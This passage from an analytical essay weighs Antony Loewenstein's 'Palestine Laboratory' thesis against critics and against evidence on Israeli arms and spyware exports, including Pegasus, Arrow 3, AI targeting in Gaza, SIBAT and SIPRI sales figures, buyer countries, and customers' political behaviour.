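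Hever, the political economist who endorsed Loewenstein's book, explains the objection in a review of Machold's later work. Israeli arms companies boast that their products are battle-proven, and activists who repeat the boast as an accusation also tell the world that the products work. Machold based this objection on extensive fieldwork, including interviews with representatives of Israeli security companies.

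Loewenstein sometimes does what Machold describes. When an interviewer asked about the weapons that European states bought from Israel after Russia invaded Ukraine, he said that all of it was "first developed and tested in Palestine, hence Europe's interest in the technology". His list included missile defence shields, but Israel developed its longer-range interceptors to stop ballistic missiles from states such as Iraq and Iran, so he endorsed the manufacturers' products more strongly than the facts support. He is more sceptical elsewhere in the interview, where he puts "effective" in quotation marks, calls the "Start-Up Nation" a marketing tool, and suggests that Israel's reliance on digital surveillance left it exposed on 7 October.

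Loewenstein is not known to have replied to Machold in writing, though a 2025 Jewish Currents podcast episode, *Debating the "Palestine Laboratory"*, discussed the disagreement. Even if Machold is right, his criticism weakens the claim about testing much more than the claim about selling, because a product can sell on a reputation it hasn't earned.

In his 2024 book *Fabricating Homeland Security*, Machold replaces the metaphor of a laboratory with that of a factory. He argues that security experts "fabricate" security, meaning that they both manufacture it and make it up. His main case is India. After attacks on Mumbai, Israeli security officials scorned India's response, and many implied that their expertise could have prevented the attacks. According to Hever, the Indian state then hired Israeli firms to train its forces. But the summary of an interview with Machold, Metacast's *Rhys Machold,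 "Fabricating Homeland Security"* (2025), mentions "unexpected resistance" in India to Israeli security products.

Hever thinks the war in Gaza has made part of Machold's argument obsolete, because Israel has abandoned the pretence of precise, professional control in favour of what he calls "indiscriminate annihilation". That may describe how Israel has fought the war, but Israeli officials still advertise their expertise, as the Defense Ministry's statements show.

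Machold has since extended his criticism in *The Myth of Israeli Innovation* (Jewish Currents, 2025), arguing that Israel's reputation as an inventor hides its long dependence on Western patrons for arms and support. Loewenstein stresses how much customers depend on Israel. If Israel mainly depends on Western governments instead, they may protect it for reasons that have little to do with what it sells them.

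### The economics of any arms industry

Meghar, whose review faulted the book for lacking an analytical framework, says it leaves out capitalism. Arms companies everywhere seek profit and answer to shareholders, she argues, which gives them an incentive "to sustain or even manufacture conditions of conflict and repression". On this view, Loewenstein may have mistaken a general feature of the arms business for an Israeli one. Comparing Israeli firms with those from other countries, such as the United States or France, would help to show how much difference the occupation makes.

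Loewenstein partly addresses this by acknowledging that American companies learn from wars too, but he has not published a reply to Meghar. Her framework doesn't fully fit Israel, because two of the country's three big arms makers, Israel Aerospace Industries and Rafael, have long belonged to the state. Only Elbit fits her description of a company accountable to private shareholders. A government that owns arms companies can want their profits, but it can also keep them running for strategic reasons when they lose money.

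### Embargoes and a small home market

Writers sympathetic to Israel seem to have paid little attention to the book's claims about arms. Chris Mitchell, a former editor of The Australian, has attacked Loewenstein, but the columns that Loewenstein mentions in *Spain's El Salto interview on the Palestine lab* targeted support for a one-state solution. The strongest alternative explanation of the exports comes from people who know the industry.

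Uzi Rubin, a former head of Israel's missile defence organisation, gave another explanation of the exports in a 2018 history for the Jerusalem Institute for Strategy and Security. Before 1967, Israel bought most of its major weapons abroad. France, its main supplier, imposed an embargo on the eve of the war that year. Britain had let Israel expect to buy its new Chieftain tank in return for lessons from the tank battles of 1956, but then banned the sale. Israel responded by trying to build its own major weapons. It succeeded with the Merkava tank, but in 1987 cancelled its most ambitious project, the Lavi fighter, because of the cost and American pressure. Israel Aerospace Industries had to lay off almost a third of its workers. After that, Rubin writes, the industry's future lay in exports.

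Lifshitz (2020), a former director-general of Israel's Finance Ministry, says in *The Strategic Importance of the Defense Industries in Israel* that exports began mainly to spread development costs over more units and to keep factories and engineers busy when the army isn't buying. If a missile costs $500 million to develop and the Israeli army buys 1,000, for example, development adds $500,000 to the price of each. If foreign customers buy another 3,000, that falls to $125,000. By 2017, according to Rubin, foreign sales brought in three-quarters of the industry's revenue.

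Israeli companies must export to survive, which explains why Israel exports so much without any reference to the occupation. It also helps explain why Israel has sold to almost anyone, since such companies can't easily be choosy about buyers. Loewenstein has no known rebuttal to this, and he offers another motive that doesn't depend on the laboratory argument. He writes that a main reason Israel worked with dictatorships was to serve American interests and stay relevant to Washington.

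Rubin's history of the drone challenges Loewenstein's argument more directly. During the fighting along the Suez Canal and the Jordan Valley before the 1973 war, an intelligence officer put a camera on a radio-controlled model aeroplane, which led to Israel's first surveillance drone, the Mastiff. In 1982, Israel used drones and guided weapons to destroy Syria's air defences in Lebanon without losing an aircraft, and Rubin says this success set off an export boom. He agrees with Loewenstein that combat sells weapons, but in his account the combat that mattered was against a state's missile batteries. This account still has some connection to the Palestinians, because Israel had invaded Lebanon to fight the Palestine Liberation Organization, but destroying Syria's air defences was very different from testing methods of control on people under occupation.

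Rubin writes as a proud insider and says little about how customers used what they bought. Self-reliance also has limits as an explanation. Yitzhak Rabin, the defence minister when Israel cancelled the Lavi, considered full independence self-deception, because an embargo on engines would be as effective as one on finished tanks. *Commentary on the value of domestic arms industries* (2017), which uses Israel as a case, similarly concludes that only the largest states can secure their own supply. It finds that a domestic industry's real value comes in wartime, when companies that work closely with an army can help it adapt quickly. This resembles Loewenstein's idea of the laboratory as accumulated experience, but it applies to any war.

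A need to export also doesn't guarantee buyers. *Israel's defence industry* (2025) attributes the industry's success partly to its skill in adapting to changes in the arms market and its use of civilian technology. Lifshitz adds that most of Israel's civilian high-tech industry no longer has any link to defence, although he thinks the army and arms makers contributed enormously to it in the past. Loewenstein's picture of soldiers carrying their skills into business therefore fits surveillance start-ups better than the technology sector as a whole.

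By the time foreign sales dominated, the industry had moved away from its purpose of serving the army. The BESA Center, an Israeli think tank, complains that most of the industry's activities are unrelated to the army's requirements. If so, some exported products may never have been in Israeli service, in which case Israel can't have proved them on Palestinians. Lifshitz notes that Israel exchanged its dependence on foreign suppliers for dependence on foreign customers. Loewenstein asks why a country would turn against its arms supplier, but an industry that depends on exports also has reason to fear losing a customer.

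Accounts differ on how much Israel as a whole depends on the trade. When activists challenged NSO's export licence in 2016, the Supreme Court judge Esther Hayut said that "our economy, as it happens, rests not a little on that export". She is quoted in *How Israeli Spyware Endangers Activists Across the Globe*, an extract from the book published by In These Times. Lifshitz, writing before the recent boom, judged that the arms industry no longer had much effect on growth or employment.

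### The Defense Ministry's reasons

In *All-Time Defense Export Record* (2026), a statement on its 2025 results, Israel's Ministry of Defense gives several reasons for exporting. Sales help pay for the army's expansion when budgets are tight, strengthen the industry and advance "foreign policy goals". Amir Baram, the ministry's director general, says the budget for building up the army now "relies heavily" on export partnerships. This is a modern form of the self-reliance argument, in which foreign customers help finance Israel's own forces.

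The ministry credits the recent growth partly to the performance of Israeli weapons in combat, but its officials also give other causes. Yair Kulas, who heads its export directorate, SIBAT, points out that many countries have raised their defence budgets. Baram cites a reform that reduced regulation and opened new markets, and the statement describes a "significant easing" of export licensing. Easier licensing could increase sales even if buyers did not care where Israel had used a weapon.

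The reference to foreign policy supports Loewenstein on one point, because it shows that Israel openly treats arms exports as a tool of diplomacy. But the ministry doesn't name the goals, which could include cooperation against Iran or closer ties with Europe as well as protection from pressure over the occupation.

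## What the evidence shows about testing, sales, buyers and political cover

### Pegasus, Arrow 3 and AI targeting

Pegasus was sold abroad before its first known use in the occupied Palestinian territories, the reverse of what we would expect if Israel proves its products on Palestinians before exporting them. NSO Group signed a contract with the Mexican military in 2011, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in The Times of Israel's *Mexico continues to target activists with Israeli-made Pegasus spyware*. The Israeli police also bought it later, in December 2013, according to Calcalist's *Israel police uses NSO's Pegasus to spy on citizens*.

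The first evidence of Pegasus among Palestinians is weak. It comes from *Hide and Seek* (2018), a report by Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates spyware. An infected phone looks up the names of its operator's servers through its internet provider, which keeps a temporary record of the request. Citizen Lab searched such records around the world for names it had linked to Pegasus. It found suspected infections in Palestine by an operator that had been active since March 2018 and seemed to have other targets in Israel, Qatar, Turkey, the Netherlands and the United States. The method locates the provider's server, not the phone, so it can place an infection in the wrong country. The searches also began only in July 2018, so they could not detect infections that had already ended.

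Citizen Lab and Amnesty International provide much firmer evidence in their joint report, *Devices of Palestinian Human Rights Defenders Hacked with NSO Group's Pegasus Spyware* (2021). Logs from the phones of six Palestinian human rights workers contained the names of processes both groups had already tied to Pegasus. The earliest infection began in July 2020, nine years after the Mexican contract. Four of the phones used only Israeli SIM cards, and NSO Group had said that exported versions of Pegasus could not hack Israeli numbers. That makes an Israeli agency a plausible suspect, but Citizen Lab did not identify the operator.

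Somebody may have used Pegasus on Palestinians earlier, since researchers can find spyware only on phones they are given to examine, and they did not know of Pegasus until 2016. But Loewenstein would need evidence of its use on Palestinians before 2011 to call them the first test subjects, and none is known. The order of events does fit his argument for the Heron drone, which Israel flew over Palestinians for years before Frontex used it, and for the tear-gas drone used at the 2018 Gaza protests.

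Arrow 3 fits the testing claim worst of all. It intercepts long-range ballistic missiles above the atmosphere, and Israel developed it with the US Missile Defense Agency. *Israel signs Arrow contract with Germany* (Fiorenza) reports that the German and Israeli defence ministers signed a declaration of intent for the sale on 28 September 2023. The system had been in service since 2017 but had never intercepted anything in combat. *Israeli Arrow System Downs First Missiles in Combat* (Giveh, 2023) describes its first combat interception, on 9 November, of a missile that the Houthis had presumably fired from Yemen. Israel signed the final contract two weeks later. Germany had therefore chosen Arrow 3 before the system had any combat record, and its first interception had nothing to do with controlling Palestinians. Germany paid from the €100 billion fund that it set up after Russia invaded Ukraine,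 which suggests that concern about Russia was a more likely motive.

The most likely cases of new testing since October 2023 are the AI systems that the Israeli army has reportedly used to choose targets in Gaza. Leila Katibah describes three of them in MERIP. Lavender marks people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, based partly, she writes, on whether they share a WhatsApp group with a suspect. Gospel also generates targets. The army uses Where's Daddy to bomb suspects in their homes, often at night when their families are there. Intelligence officers who worked with Lavender put its error rate at about 10 percent, and Katibah says it has wrongly flagged police officers, civil defence workers and people with the same name as a militant.

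Katibah calls Gaza a testing ground for these systems and predicts that Israel's AI weapons are "bound to be exported for profit", but she documents no sale. An army trying out new software on a captive population would come close to what Loewenstein means by a laboratory. Evidence of exports may be easier to find among the private companies involved. Katibah writes that Unit 8200 runs a face recognition programme with technology from Corsight, an Israeli firm that, unlike the army, can sell its product openly. She also describes how Shalev Hulio, a co-founder of NSO Group, went to the Gaza border in November 2023 to film the launch video for his new company, Dream Security. The company was using Gaza for marketing, whether or not it had tested anything there.

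### What drives the sales

Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, has made a version of the claim that battlefield success helps sell Israeli weapons. When the Israel Ministry of Defense published its 2025 export figures in June 2026, he spoke of a "clear and unmistakable thread" connecting the army's battlefield achievements, the industry's abilities and its success abroad. A year earlier, in the ministry's *Israel Sets New Record in Defense Exports* (2025), he had called the previous record a "direct result" of successes against Hamas, Hezbollah, the Houthis and Iran.

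Katz has an interest in crediting the army, but his statement matters because he is confirming something Israel's critics allege. But his statement is broader than Loewenstein's claim. In 2026 he named Gaza, Lebanon, Iran and Yemen together, and a buyer impressed by the interception of Iranian missiles may not care what happened in Gaza. His officials also credited larger foreign defence budgets and easier licensing.

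The sales figures don't show how much each cause contributed. According to *Israel Defense Exports Update*, SIBAT's totals for signed contracts rose from $7.3 billion in 2019 to $11.4 billion in 2021, an increase of about 57 percent, close to Loewenstein's figure of 55 percent. The total had reached $19.2 billion by 2025. The ministry's series starts at $5.8 billion in 2015, so exports slightly more than tripled in a decade, rather than quadrupling as the ministry says.

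The same series includes a rarely mentioned fall of 22 percent, from $9.4 billion in contracts in 2017 to $7.3 billion in 2019, although the occupation continued and Israel was using new equipment at the Gaza fence. Something else must explain the swings from year to year, and the size of individual deals is an obvious candidate. Contracts worth at least $100 million made up 53 percent of the 2025 total. Germany's second Arrow order, approved that December, was worth about $3.1 billion. If SIBAT counted it in 2025, it made up about a sixth of that total.

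Comparing Israel with other exporters gives Loewenstein more support. *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025*, a fact sheet by George, Djokic and colleagues (2026) from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), measures the volume of major arms delivered. Israel's exports grew by 56 percent between 2016–20 and 2021–25, while the world total grew by 9.2 percent. American exports rose by 27 percent and French exports by 21 percent. Israel's exports therefore grew much faster than the general boom in arms spending would predict. But Italy's exports rose by 157 percent, and Italy has no occupation to use in marketing its weapons. George and colleagues also say that Israel's exports grew despite "growing reluctance" to buy from it because of civilian deaths in Gaza. They point to strong demand for air defence. At the end of 2025 Israel had at least 78 land-based air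 defence systems on order for foreign customers, more than any other large exporter.

Israeli officials clearly believe that a combat record helps sell weapons, since they worry about losing this advantage. Fabian (2026), in *Israeli arms sales break record for 5th year in row*, reports their concern that Israel is no longer one of the few suppliers of "combat-proven" weapons now that other countries' systems have been used extensively in Ukraine. This is some of the best evidence that combat use helps sales, because officials have little reason to invent a weakness. It also means that the advantage comes from war in general, so a manufacturer whose missiles have worked against Russia can advertise them the same way.

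Loewenstein's expectation that the defence sector would keep growing can be checked against these figures. He gave it in the interview his publisher posted in October 2023, weeks after Israel's surveillance around Gaza had failed to prevent the Hamas attack. He expected growth because many countries still relied too heavily on Israeli surveillance technology, Russia's invasion of Ukraine was pushing European states to buy missile shields, and the attack had brought Israel Western sympathy.

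Loewenstein was right about the growth and about missile shields. Missiles, rockets and air defence rose from 36 percent of contracts in 2023 to 48 percent in 2024. The evidence for his point about surveillance is weaker. Intelligence and cyber products fell from 4 percent of the total in 2024 to 2 percent in 2025, or from roughly $590 million to $380 million, although cameras and other observation equipment rose from 6 to 22 percent. The ministry doesn't say how much of that equipment is used to watch borders or crowds and how much to guide weapons. The reluctance that SIPRI describes suggests that Israel soon lost some sympathy because of the war. Russia was the strongest of his reasons for expecting growth.

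### Who buys, and what they buy

The regional shares in SIBAT's figures change a good deal from one year to the next.

| Share of contracts by value | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 35% | 54% | 36% |
| Asia-Pacific | 48% | 23% | 32% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 3% | 12% | 15% |
| North America | 9% | 9% | 13% |
| Latin America | 4% | 1% | 2% |
| Africa | 1% | 1% | 2% |

Missiles and air defence made up 29 percent of the 2025 total and drones only 4 percent. According to SIPRI, the main recipients of Israel's major arms exports in 2021–25 were India with 29 percent, Germany with 21 percent and the United States with 7.8 percent. These figures would surprise anyone who knew the trade only from Loewenstein's book, with its dictators, spyware and border drones. Measured in money, much of the business consists of expensive conventional weapons, and two of the three biggest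 customers are Western democracies.

But the value of sales is a poor measure of the repression they enable. Germany's second Arrow order cost about eight times as much as all the intelligence and cyber contracts that Israeli companies signed in 2025. An interceptor can sit unused for decades without harming anyone, whereas a government can use a single spyware system on many journalists. The Galil rifles in Guatemala would be a tiny share of the total in a table like SIBAT's. SIPRI counts only major arms and found deliveries to 47 states, while Loewenstein, who includes spyware, face recognition and other surveillance equipment, writes of sales to more than 130.

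Regions are no better as a guide to the kind of government buying. "Europe" includes both Germany and Hungary, where Orbán's government was a Pegasus customer. Regional shares also don't show what a democracy does with its purchases, which is half of the claim about buyers. The Israeli officials who announced the 2025 results did not say which countries had bought cyber products, the category where the buyer's identity would matter most.

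*Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?* (Feldstein and Kot, 2023) gives a more useful count for spyware and phone forensics. Loewenstein took from it his figure of 56 governments that bought from Israeli-linked firms. Its inventory covers 2011 to 2023 and lists 74 buyers in all, rather than the 75 Loewenstein gives. Of these, 44 are autocracies and 30 are democracies.

Those totals set a minimum for the share of buyers that were autocracies. Of the 74 governments, 56 had bought from an Israeli-linked firm and 18 had not. Even if all 18 were autocracies, the other 26 autocracies must have been buyers, so autocracies made up at least 46 percent of the 56. By the same reasoning, at least 12 of the 56 were democracies. This strongly supports Loewenstein's claim about buyers, and it doesn't depend on any one scandal.

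The count gives the same weight to a police force that bought one forensics kit as to a regime that hacked hundreds of phones. Feldstein and Kot also warn that journalists concentrated on a few market leaders, including NSO Group, and may have overlooked other sellers. The count provides little support for the claim that use on Palestinians attracts buyers. SMEX (2025), a digital rights group in Beirut, finds that Israeli companies seem to dominate the spyware market in West Asia and North Africa. But it also finds that governments there used to favour Hacking Team, an Italian firm, so they wanted spyware before they turned to Israeli suppliers.

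### How customers have behaved

The best evidence for the political cover claim predates the war in Gaza, and most of it originates with the New York Times. Robinson's *How Israel's Pegasus Spyware Stoked the Surveillance Debate* cites the newspaper's finding that Mexico and Panama began voting with Israel on some matters at the UN General Assembly after they received Pegasus. Robinson adds that other factors may have influenced the votes, and that Israeli officials deny trading spyware for votes. The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, similarly reports that Israel offered India Pegasus in 2017 as part of a $2 billion package that included missiles. It reports that India later voted with Israel to deny a Palestinian human rights group observer status at the UN's Economic and Social Council.

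Esquivel Golcher, Jaccard and Blau (2026), in *Co-Founder of Controversial Spyware Firm Had Israeli Diplomatic Passport*, found migration records showing that Hulio entered Panama in December 2013 on an Israeli diplomatic passport. Hulio denies the allegations about the passport and about representing the state. If the records are accurate, they tie NSO Group's business abroad more closely to the Israeli government, but they can't show that Panama promised anything in exchange for the spyware.

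The war put far more pressure on these relationships. Germany should be a strong case for Loewenstein, because it is Israel's second-largest customer and got 55 percent of its imported major arms from Israel in 2021–25. Yet in August 2025 its government stopped approving exports of arms that Israel could use in Gaza, a restriction it lifted that November. The Israel Ministry of Defense's *Historic Milestone* (2025) describes the handover of the first Arrow 3 system, where the ministry's director general, Amir Baram, welcomed the end of the embargo but complained that Germany should never have imposed it on an ally. Two weeks after the handover, the Bundestag approved the second Arrow order, which made the deal Israel's largest arms export ever, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

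Germany imposed a partial, short embargo despite its dependence on Israel. It did not join Britain, France and several other countries in recognising a Palestinian state in September 2025, which Loewenstein could reasonably see as restraint by a customer. But Germany agreed to buy Arrow 3 only in 2023, and its sense of obligation to Israel because of the Holocaust is decades older. Israel also depends on Germany, which supplied 31 percent of its imported major arms.

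Spain went much further. It recognised Palestine in May 2024, paused at least one contract with an Israeli company, and in October 2025 its parliament approved an embargo on arms purchases from Israel as well as sales to it. Israel was not among Spain's three main arms suppliers, so Spain had less to lose than Germany. The contrast fits Loewenstein's argument that customers who rely on Israel hesitate to oppose it, but it fits equally well with the opposite explanation, that governments that already feel close to Israel are more willing to rely on it for weapons.

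Britain's record is harder to reconcile with the claim. Israel was its second-largest foreign supplier of major arms in 2021–25, though far behind the United States. Eichner (2026) reports in *UK nearly triples blocked arms export licences to Israel* that Britain still suspended about 30 licences for arms exports to Israel in 2024 and had refused more than 50 further applications by September 2026. It largely exempted parts for the American-designed F-35 fighter on national security grounds. Fabian mentions other Western European governments that cancelled purchases or sanctioned Israeli firms, and France barred Israel from having a national pavilion at the 2026 Eurosatory arms fair. These governments were mostly reacting to the war in Gaza, but Britain also recognised Palestine, which comes closer to opposing the occupation itself.

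India, the largest customer, has given Israel mixed support at the UN. In June 2025 it abstained when the General Assembly demanded a ceasefire in Gaza, and in September it voted for a declaration supporting a Palestinian state. Neither vote affected the arms trade. The Israel Ministry of Defense's *Ahead of India's PM Visit to Israel* describes a seminar for the two countries' defence industries a week before Prime Minister Narendra Modi was due to arrive. India has not used its position as a buyer to press Israel over the occupation, but its earlier sympathy with Israel's policies, which Loewenstein stresses, could explain this even without the arms trade.

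The Arab states that established relations with Israel in 2020, and kept them through the war, come closest to what Loewenstein predicts. The region's share of Israeli contracts also grew. Morocco got 24 percent of its imported major arms from Israel in 2021–25, and Katibah writes that in June 2024 the country let an Israeli warship carrying weapons dock after Spain had refused. SIPRI also considers Morocco's long rivalry with Algeria a major reason for its arms imports. The United Arab Emirates has an even more pressing reason to stay close to Israel, which has helped protect it from attack. According to Fabian, Israel sent it an Iron Dome system during the recent conflict with Iran, with a crew who shot down Iranian missiles. Even so, the Emirates warned Israel in September 2025 that annexing the West Bank would cross a "red line".
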